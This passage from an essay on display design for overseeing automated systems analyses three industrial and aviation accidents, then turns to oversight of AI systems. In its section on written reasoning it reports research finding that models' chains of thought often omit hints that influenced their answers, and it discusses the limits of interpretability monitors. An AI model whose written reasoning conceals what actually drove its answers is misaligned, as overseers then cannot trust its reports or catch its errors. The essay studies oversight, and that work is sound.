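A new display format can correct only the last two. A drawing based on a stuck sensor is also wrong, and operators may trust it more than a bare number. The mass-balance graph can at least show that readings conflict, though not always which one is wrong.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

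The accident began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March with an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction", as Kemeny (1979), chairman of the presidential inquiry, called it in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. Pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which normally carried heat away from the reactor's cooling water. The cooling water grew hotter and expanded. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, and a relief valve opened. The valve was at the top of the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours.

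The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control room's indicator light for this valve showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open. A label such as "close signal sent" would have removed the ambiguity, but the operators would still have needed another way to find out the valve's position.

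No instrument measured the amount of water in the reactor either. The crew judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which is a good guide as long as the rest of the circuit is full of liquid, because any gain or loss of water then changes that level. A hole at the top of the pressurizer let the pressure fall until water began to boil elsewhere in the circuit. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there was high while the reactor was running short of water.

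Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were trained and accustomed to keeping the water in the pressurizer at a specified level, and they feared that the circuit was "going solid", or filling completely with water and losing its steam cushion, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

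The indicator light is the best-known part of this accident, but the water-level reading seems to have mattered more. The same inquiry concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the crew had not reduced the emergency flow. The crew would therefore have prevented the core damage if they had distrusted the level reading and kept the flow up, even if they still believed the light.

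A mimic diagram using the same signals would not have helped with either error. It would have shown a closed valve and, if it filled a drawing of the reactor according to the pressurizer level, a full reactor. A mass-balance graph would have needed a measurement of the flow through the relief valve. But the control room did have readings of pressure and temperature, which together determine whether water can remain liquid. Water at 600 °F is liquid at the plant's normal pressure but boils below about 1,500 pounds per square inch. A graph could show the boiling curve and mark the reactor's current condition as a dot. When the dot crossed the curve, the operators would have had a reason to distrust the pressurizer level.

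It is less certain that they would have looked at such a graph. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, so a lit alarm meant little even on an ordinary day. Some important indicators were on the back of the panel, several instruments went off scale, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind. Supervisors and engineers who joined the operators also took a long time to recognise the damage.

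In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required American nuclear plants to show relief valve position using a signal from the valve itself or from the flow in its outlet pipe. It also required a display of how close the coolant was to boiling and a console that gathered the most important safety readings in one place. The valve signal supplied a missing measurement, while the other two mostly combined data that control rooms already had.

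### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline, after a month of maintenance. They overfilled a 170-foot tower that used heat to separate a liquid into lighter and heavier parts. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a cloud that exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigated it.

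The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the liquid level in the tower hour by hour. The level instrument measured only a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet of the tower. The night shift pumped in liquid until the instrument read 99%, which corresponded to just under 9 feet, but the actual level was about 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident, so it could give no further warning. An independent alarm that should have sounded at 7.9 feet did not, and nobody noticed.

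At 9:51 a.m. the day shift began pumping in more liquid. The day shift's board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, had closed the valve through which heavy liquid left the tower, because he believed that his instructions were to send none to storage. For the next three hours the level indicator moved in the wrong direction:

| Time | True level | Level shown to the operator |
|---|---|---|
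| 11:16 a.m. | 67 feet | 8.65 feet (93%) |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 feet | 8.4 feet (88%) |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 feet | 8.0 feet (80%) |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 feet | 7.9 feet (78%) |

The board operator trusted the indicator and thought the level was falling because the tower was heating up, as he had seen in earlier startups. When the pressure rose, the crew attributed it to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which they had also seen before. The operator began to open the outlet valve at 12:42, and liquid started to leave at 12:59. But this hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded further and spilled over the top at 1:14. The vapor cloud exploded six minutes later.

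Nothing measured the level above 9 feet, and the signal within the bottom 9 feet was false. A realistic picture that filled the tower with colour up to the indicated level would have made matters worse, because it would have shown a nearly empty tower. A picture drawn to scale might still have helped by marking the part of the tower the instrument covered, which on a drawing 17 centimetres tall would be a strip within the bottom 9 millimetres. An operator who saw that strip nearly full, with a blank space above it, might have wondered whether the liquid had already risen past the instrument's range.

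The data that the display failed to relate were more useful. At 10:10 a.m. the control system indicated that 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and 4,100 were leaving. The outflow figure was false, since the valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even so, the two figures were enough to expose the error:

1. The difference between them is 15,900 barrels a day, or about 27,800 gallons an hour, at 42 gallons to the barrel.
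2. The tower held 154,800 gallons over its 170 feet, or about 910 gallons per foot.
3. The level should therefore have been rising by about 30 feet an hour, when the indicator showed it falling.

With no outflow, the liquid would have risen about 38 feet an hour. At that rate, a level of 13 feet at 9:51 would have reached 67 feet at 11:16, the same as the investigators' figure. The true level was later higher than this estimate because the liquid expanded as it warmed.

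The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the control board display did not give adequate information about the imbalance between the flows. Of the three accidents, this is probably the strongest case for showing the relations between variables as a picture, because a graph of the flows would have shown the imbalance despite the false outflow reading, which was too small to hide it.

The board operator had said he knew that the valve was shut and that liquid was going in, so he did not need a graph to learn that the flows were unequal. In a startup, more liquid has to enter than leave for a while, so an operator would see a leaning line on the balance graph every time and might take it as normal. A display that compared the total pumped in since the start with the tower's capacity would have been harder to dismiss as normal. At 20,000 barrels a day, an empty tower fills completely in about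 four and a half hours. The board operator was also running two other units, and BP had not assigned the additional board operator that a staffing assessment had recommended for startups.

The investigators recommended that the refinery install several level indicators on its distillation towers and configure the control displays to show the balance of material in each tower. The extra indicators would measure levels that had gone unmeasured or provide a check on a false signal. The balance display would show how the flow into a tower compared with the flow out.

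### Air Inter Flight 148, 1992

Flight 148, an Airbus A320, was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg in cloud and darkness on the evening of 20 January 1992. While preparing for the approach, the captain had calculated a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot accepted a descent command either as an angle or as a rate in feet per minute. The pilot set both with the same knob, read both in the same window, and switched between them with a separate button. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

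The correct descent would have been about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the last minute second by second:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 58 | The autopilot begins the descent from 5,000 feet, at the correct distance from the airport |
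| 44 | The descent passes 1,000 feet per minute |
| 37 | It settles at about 3,300 feet per minute |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the correct path |
| 28 | The captain notices the high speed and extends the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft is about 550 feet below the minimum height for its distance, and neither pilot calls out the check |
| 16 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent |
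| 1 | An automatic voice announces "two hundred" feet |

The flight recorder did not store whether the autopilot was following a descent angle or a descent rate, so the investigators simulated both. Even the steepest angle a pilot could select, 9.9 degrees, produced at most about 3,050 feet per minute, noticeably less than the recorded rate. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly following a rate.

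They could not establish why. The captain may have forgotten to switch to angles, pressed an identical button, next to the knob, that changed the units of altitude, or dialled in the number from his briefing without thinking about the mode. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct causes of the accident* (1993) rates these explanations as "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel as "very improbable".

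The design made such a slip easy. The numerals in the window were about three times as large as the letters that identified the mode, and "33" stood for a four-digit quantity. The button for changing the mode was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob. A hurried pilot could set a number and start the descent in one continuous movement of the knob, without touching the button. Pilots had learned Airbus's method of checking every selection on the main flight display. That display showed the selected heading, altitude and speed but not the selected descent angle or rate, so they could not check this command there.

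The ambiguous code may explain how the excessive descent began, but not why neither pilot noticed it for nearly a minute. The vertical speed indicator correctly showed the rate, and for about the last 40 seconds it should have been amber, the colour for an abnormal value. Its needle stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, and beyond that the pilots had to read the rate from two digits beside it. The altimeter reading also fell rapidly. When the captain extended the airbrakes, he was evidently looking at the main display, but he corrected the excess speed without asking what had caused it.

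Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. For this, they had a navigation screen that could show the aircraft on a map, but they had no comparable picture of its height. To check whether they were too low, they had to read the distance, look up the minimum height for that distance on a paper chart, and compare it with the altimeter.

The flight director may also have reassured them. Its crossed bars, which work like the pointers the Soviet pilots followed, stayed centred throughout because the autopilot was following the command exactly.

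The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) calls for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected descent value on the main display. Airbus aircraft now have both. The FAA reports that the window later showed a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", and that the main display shows the selected mode and value. These changes remove the ambiguity, at least for a pilot who looks at the window or the main display.

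The same recommendations call for a study of pictures of the vertical path, with high ground and safe altitudes marked. Such a picture shows height against distance, as the map shows the aircraft against its route. It would have helped Flight 148 only if it had shown where the aircraft was heading. The aircraft did not drop below the correct path until 32 seconds before impact, so a profile showing only its current position would have looked acceptable for almost half of the descent. A line projected ahead of the aircraft would have met the mountain on the display much earlier.

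The pilots might still not have looked at the vertical speed indicator. The investigators thought it was adequate for a crew that understood its situation but too weak to alert one that did not. They also questioned whether amber was the right colour, since pilots learn that amber means action will be needed later and red means immediate danger.

### Other causes and the problem of hindsight

All three inquiries also found causes unrelated to the form of the displays. At Three Mile Island, the operators' training had not prepared them for the accident. The emergency procedure for a relief valve stuck open did not state that coolant would keep escaping unless they closed a second valve in the same line.

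At Texas City, the operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight and had no simulator for operators to practise on. The night shift left a one-line note about the filling. The only experienced supervisor went home for a family emergency at 10:47 a.m., and nobody replaced him. Supervisors started the unit although they knew the level instrument was faulty. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years.

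The Air Inter pilots had only 162 and 61 hours of flying time on the A320. They talked little, omitted several required checks, and changed their approach late after an unclear exchange with the controller. The airline had not fitted a ground proximity warning system, partly because of its record of false alarms. In a simulation, such a system gave a useful warning 18 seconds before impact. Trained crews take 5 or 6 seconds on average to react, and the autopilot would have needed about 7 seconds to stop the descent. The Commission of Investigation declined to say that a warning would have saved the aircraft, because crews who are sure of their position have dismissed correct warnings as false.

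These causes make it hard to judge how much a better display would have helped. A rested operator with one unit to watch might have worked out the balance of the Texas City tower without a graph, and an exhausted one might have ignored the graph. Investigators can also describe the same events differently. BP's investigation, as reported in EHS Today's *BP* (2005), emphasised that staff had failed to follow procedures. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board agreed that the operators had departed from the startup procedure, but found that it was out of date and that most of the previous 19 startups had also departed from written procedures.

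Hindsight makes the displays look worse, because investigators know which of the hundred alarms mattered and what happened in the end. The French Commission of Investigation warned that its understanding might differ substantially from what anyone knew at the time, and said it could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the cockpit's layout and the accident. Inquiries also study only the cases that ended badly. The tower's level had also been high in most earlier startups at Texas City, and none of them had ended in a similar explosion. A display can therefore be flawed for years without visible harm, and operators may conclude that their way of working is safe.

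The hindsight objection is weaker when somebody identified the problem before the accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because of the rising level. The reactor was at only 9% power and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote afterwards that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. A regulator and an engineer at another electricity company also recognised the danger, but nobody passed the warning on to the plants. Before the Texas City accident, operators had also reported that the level instrument needed repair.

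Testing before the A320 entered service did not expose the problem with its descent window. Observers recorded 81 crew errors on 50 certification flights and another 16 on 20 simulator flights, but none appeared to involve confusion over the flight modes. The surviving records do not show for certain which modes the crews used, so the tests may have included few descents in which a pilot could have confused the modes.

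## Displays for overseeing automation and AI systems

The crew of Flight 148 had a working vertical speed indicator, but they did not know what their autopilot was set to do. Supervisors of an automatic system have to follow both the controllers and the process, and a controller that works well can make the process harder to follow.

Suppose the cooling-water tank has an automatic controller that holds the level at 2.14 metres by adjusting the inlet valve, which admits 15 litres per second when fully open. The outflow is 9 litres per second, so the valve normally stands 60% open. A crack then starts to leak, and the leak grows by 1 litre per second every hour. The controller opens the valve further to compensate, so the level stays steady. After six hours the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer keep up with the leak. An hour later the leak has reached 7 litres per second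 and, if the tank's floor measures 20 square metres, the level is falling by 18 centimetres an hour. Because the level was steady for the first six hours, the leak appears to the operator to have just begun.

The level gauge was correct throughout. A bar showing how far the controller had opened the valve, with marks for its usual position and its limit, would have revealed the leak within a few hours. The balance graph would have too, since more water was entering than leaving while the level stayed constant. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists this kind of masking among the ways automation can fail even though all its parts work. Automatic systems can also work against each other or keep running outside the conditions they were designed for.

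### Seeing into the automation

The usual remedy is what engineers call automation transparency, which means designing the display so that operators can observe the automation's responsibilities, actions, goals and effects. The word is confusing because in computer networks and remote control, a "transparent" system is one that the user does not notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the two meanings "seeing-into" and "seeing-through", and suggest the older word "apparency" for the first.

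Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor was wrong. Skraaning and colleagues reproduce emails between the developers and the regulator to show that Boeing had meant to keep MCAS out of the pilots' sight. In their account, the automation did what its designers intended but became uncontrollable because of its input. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* describes the case as a catastrophic failure of transparency. A display fed by the same sensor would also have been wrong about the angle of the nose, but it could have correctly shown that MCAS was moving the controls.

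Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested automation transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automation that works on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and the interlocks that block an action until some condition holds. Transparency improved the crews' performance in both. In the third, separate "agent" displays represented an automatic system that carried out whole procedures, and the benefit did not appear.

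Several things changed between the experiments, so it is hard to say why. A mark beside a valve can show whether an interlock is blocking it. A display needs much more space to show the plan of a system that works through a procedure, its current step and the conditions for moving to the next one. The crews also had less to do themselves in the third experiment. Like the Soviet pilots in automatic flight, they may have had little reason to look at a display they did not need in order to act. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously concluded that designers should not assume the principle extends to automation that behaves like an agent.

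Much of the other research has used the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for the American military. The model has three levels, which roughly match Endsley's. The first level shows the agent's goals and actions, the second its reasons, and the third what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments meant to validate the model and found the evidence unconvincing. Displaying more levels sometimes improved performance and sometimes did not, and effects on workload were mostly weak. Of the five experimental papers they discussed on situation awareness, three reported no observations of it, one found small effects, and one found none. Designers had also interpreted the levels differently, putting the same information at different levels in different displays, so a failure could be due to either the model or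 the particular display.

Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies because the existing narrative reviews seemed inadequate, and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That is weaker than finding that it makes no difference. Several individual experiments have found a benefit:

- *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports that people who saw more of the reasoning behind automated advice used the advice more accurately, decided faster and found the work easier. Feedback meant to adjust how far they trusted the advice had no further effect.
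- *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports a gain in accuracy only among people who scored higher on a measure of attentional ability.
- Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that transparency helped, but that letting people choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting.
- van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 ships' navigators interpret the information from a system that steers clear of collisions by itself. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that in this setting transparency affected situation awareness and performance but not workload.

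A display can change which mistakes operators make without changing their average accuracy. If a computer gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right, someone who accepts everything makes 80 correct decisions. With a more informative display, the same person might reject 12 of the 20 wrong pieces but also 12 of the 80 right ones, which again makes 80 correct decisions. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, and in a power station or a busy airspace the two are rarely equally harmful.

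### Checking advice to air traffic controllers

In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) asked 16 students and staff to supervise a computer that gave advice on keeping aircraft apart. None had worked as an air traffic controller, but all had used the display in earlier experiments or courses.

The display was a ring around the aircraft the person had selected. Each point in the ring stood for a velocity the aircraft could fly. The point's direction from the centre gave the heading, and its distance gave the speed. Triangles covered the velocities that would bring the selected aircraft within 5 nautical miles of another. To resolve a conflict, the person dragged the aircraft's speed arrow out of the triangles.

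The triangles follow from geometry. Call the aircraft A and its neighbour B, with velocities v_A and v_B, and let d be the distance between them in nautical miles. They will come too close if the relative velocity v_A − v_B points within an angle θ of B, where

sin θ = 5/d

The forbidden relative velocities form a triangle with its tip at A and an angle of 2θ there. Controllers give instructions in actual rather than relative velocities, so the display shifts the whole triangle by v_B, the other aircraft's velocity. The triangle is 29 degrees wide when the other aircraft is 20 miles away and 14 degrees wide at 40 miles, so a practised user can judge roughly where that aircraft is from the triangle's shape and direction.

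Most of the computer's advice was sound, but in some runs one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its true one. The triangles used these broadcasts, while the aircraft's position on the main screen came from radar. One triangle therefore pointed in the wrong direction and left a gap that looked safe, and the computer advised flying into that gap. An error at right angles to the line of sight shifts the triangle by about 21 degrees when the aircraft is 20 miles away, but by less than 9 degrees at 50 miles. Beyond that distance, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues thought nobody would notice the shift by eye.

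All 16 participants had this display. Eight could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The experiment therefore tested only the value of this highlighting. Each run lasted just over three minutes, at three times normal speed, and contained four pieces of advice, three of which were wrong if there was a fault. The computer carried out its advice after 30 seconds unless the participant intervened. Participants thought aloud, and the experimenters counted a diagnosis as correct when the participant identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar.

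The group with the links diagnosed the fault significantly more often in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but not in simpler traffic. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, Bijsterbosch's master's thesis *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (2015), found a significant advantage in both. The links probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had eight people and the result was close to the usual threshold for significance.

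People who diagnosed the fault still often accepted the bad advice, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much of it they rejected. This was because the simulation made an aircraft available for manual control only after the computer had given advice about it, whether or not the person accepted that advice. Ten of the 16 participants used the accept and reject buttons just to gain control of an aircraft, then steered it as they liked, whether or not there was a fault. Participants gave about 20% more commands than needed in runs with a fault, and about 55% more in runs without one.

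Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues suggest that the links caused some of this by letting people see solutions other than the one the computer offered. Their data on individual participants give this only modest support. Six of the eight people with the links worked around the computer, but so did four of the eight without them, and the group with the links gave fewer commands overall (167 against 182). All sixteen, though, had a diagram that shows every safe velocity at once, and a person who can see many acceptable solutions has less reason to take the computer's. This is a drawback if oversight is meant to catch bad advice, because people will overrule good advice too, but it may be a benefit if the purpose is to keep a person capable of running the traffic.

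The computer's advice came from a script rather than an algorithm, so the diagram could not have revealed any machine reasoning. People used the diagram to check the advice against the airspace, which is different from having the advice explained, and this worked at least well enough for some of them to find a fault in the data.

Another Delft experiment tested whether people retain what they learn from such a display. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) taught 16 students the standard ways of resolving conflicts and let half of them practise with the diagram. Both groups then did about equally well without it, but training with the diagram led students to reason more laboriously aloud and think more about goals beyond the immediate conflict.

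### What overseers of AI have to do

These findings may not carry over to AI. Macnamara (2026) notes that psychologists first identified automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automatic advice, in systems that followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input. AI systems adapt to new inputs, and many imitate expert judgement, so people may favour their output even when a human source is more accurate. An operator can also learn how a fixed controller behaves by watching it over time. That knowledge is less dependable when the system responds differently to cases that look alike, or when its developer replaces the model.

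Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that grade students, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including with suitable interface tools. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

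The Act originally applied these duties to its listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

Article 14 describes what an overseer should be able to do and leaves the form of the display to the developer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, try to define the task more precisely. They distinguish taking over safely when the AI fails, which requires enough situation awareness, from detecting errors in individual outputs. A still more demanding aim is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm they cannot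 prevent.

Overseeing single outputs and overseeing the system over time require different displays. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in 200 head scans a week, of which 20 show it. At first the tool misses 5% of the bleeds, and a year later it misses 8%. The radiologist who reviews the scans would go from finding 1 miss a week to an average of 1.6, which hardly anyone would notice. Over ten weeks the totals would be about 10 and 16, and a chart of them might make somebody suspicious. But the chart depends on people finding the misses. If the radiologist trusts the tool and stops looking, the chart will show fewer misses even though the tool has not improved.

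### Reading logs and marks

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied people who oversee AI through text. They held four workshops with groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Each group checked marks that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to test answers, using printed sheets that showed a model solution, the students' answers and the points awarded. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each.

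Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for errors there, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Afterwards they said they needed a clear idea of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a way to make a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues. They then designed their ideal screens on paper. The workshops produced twelve considerations for designers but did not test whether any of the paper designs would help people find more wrong marks.

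The second study (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*) followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises. Each tutor read at least five of their conversations with it a week, without the students' names, and commented on how the AI had behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

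The tutors found the reading repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week, the researchers changed the screen so that tutors could filter conversations by length, save them for later, share them with each other, receive replies to their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the AI's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing, and in the last questionnaire most reported that they understood the task better, but they remained unsure that their work mattered. The researchers concluded that no interface change could make up for the lack of a regular way for the tutors' comments to influence the AI's behaviour.

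Both studies are more about working conditions than about whether overseers perceive the state of what they oversee. Neither compared how many errors people caught with different displays. Working conditions affect perception, since a bored tutor will skim, but changes that make the work more pleasant may not make it more effective. Several tutors used the filter to pick conversations that interested them, which would hide the AI's worst mistakes if they occur in dull conversations.

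If each of the 159 students had one conversation a week and the eight tutors each read five different ones at random, the tutors would cover 40 conversations, or about a quarter. They would miss a serious mistake that occurred in three conversations that week about 42% of the time. A better layout for the text of each conversation would not change that figure. Changing it would require a display that sorts or summarises all 159 conversations, and the tutors would then depend on whatever did the sorting or summarising.

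One tutor described a more basic difficulty, which was that the same behaviour looked like a problem in one chat and like its opposite in another. An operator who sees the water in a tank below its set level knows that something is wrong. The tutors had no agreed standard for a good hint, so two careful people could read the same log and disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

### Written reasoning as a display

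Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. This text is a symbolic display like any other, and someone has to establish how its words relate to the model's process, even though it looks like a direct view of that process. The text may describe a route to the answer that the model did not take, just as the relief valve lamp at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

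Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by introducing an influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

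Suppose hints of this sort influence 20 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 5 of them. An overseer who reads all 100 will find those 5. Of the other 95 answers, 15 (about 16%) were also influenced. Reading reasoning that mentions no hint therefore lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance of influence only from 20% to 16%. Written reasoning can serve as an alarm, because a mention of a hint is valuable evidence of influence, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the answer was not influenced.

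These models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates. The test also used questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down. When a task is long enough that the model has to write out intermediate results, the text is part of the computation, and an overseer can check those steps. If an agent multiplies two large numbers in writing and then uses the product, it probably got the product from that calculation. An overseer would find it harder to confirm why the agent did the multiplication.

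An alternative is to measure the model's internal activity, as an engineer would fit a sensor to the valve itself. A language model computes with long lists of numbers. Its developers can record all of them, but nobody knows what most of them mean. Anthropic's interpretability team has found it hard to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and easier to translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

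Such a translation reflects the model's internal state more directly than the model's own reasoning does, because it is based on measurements rather than on what the model reports. But the overseer still receives words, and if the tool describes an internal state as "uncertain about the date", the overseer has to trust that the phrase fits the numbers, with no independent gauge to check it against. Researchers can plant a known piece of information in a model and see whether the tool detects it, roughly as an engineer calibrates a meter. But a meter can be wrong between the points where it was tested, and a model has vastly more possible states to test than a tank does.

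### What can be drawn

The balance graph works because mass is conserved no matter who operates the tank or what has gone wrong. No comparable law is known for a language model. Developers can graph how often a model refuses requests, how long its answers are or how confident it is. Like the new refinery gauges, these graphs may be useful for marking when a value leaves its usual range, but they cannot show that a particular answer must be wrong. A picture of the model's layers and connections would be a mimic diagram of equipment, and would show an overseer little about faults, just as a drawing of the pipes shows little about a leak.

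The work an AI system does sometimes obeys fixed laws, such as those of accounting, even though the system itself does not. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices and keeps a log of several hundred lines, each of which looks sensible. The approved invoices add up to £46,900, but the company's bank account has fallen by £48,200. Two bars joined by a line, as on the tank display, would show the £1,300 gap at once. The overseer would not need to know anything about the model, and a mistake in the log could not hide the discrepancy because the bank's figure does not come from the agent. The Delft diagram was useful in the same way, since it showed the airspace and not the computer's reasons.

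A display like this misses the same kinds of error as the balance graph. If the agent paid the right amount to the wrong supplier, the bars would still match. The display also works only for tasks in which something is conserved, or at least counted twice by independent means. It could be used for accounts, stocks of goods and aircraft positions, but not for a tutor's hints or a student's essay.

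A designer might base a display on a rule that people have agreed on, such as the legal minimum height shown on a pilot's display. When an AI marks students' answers, for example, two nearly identical answers should get nearly the same mark. A screen could place similar answers next to each other and plot their marks as dots on a common scale. A pair marked 4 and 1 would stand out, and the overseer could read those answers first, which is better than spending 15 seconds on every answer. This display would catch only some errors, because if the AI marked every answer of a certain kind too low, the dots would form an even row and the display would not reveal the mistake.
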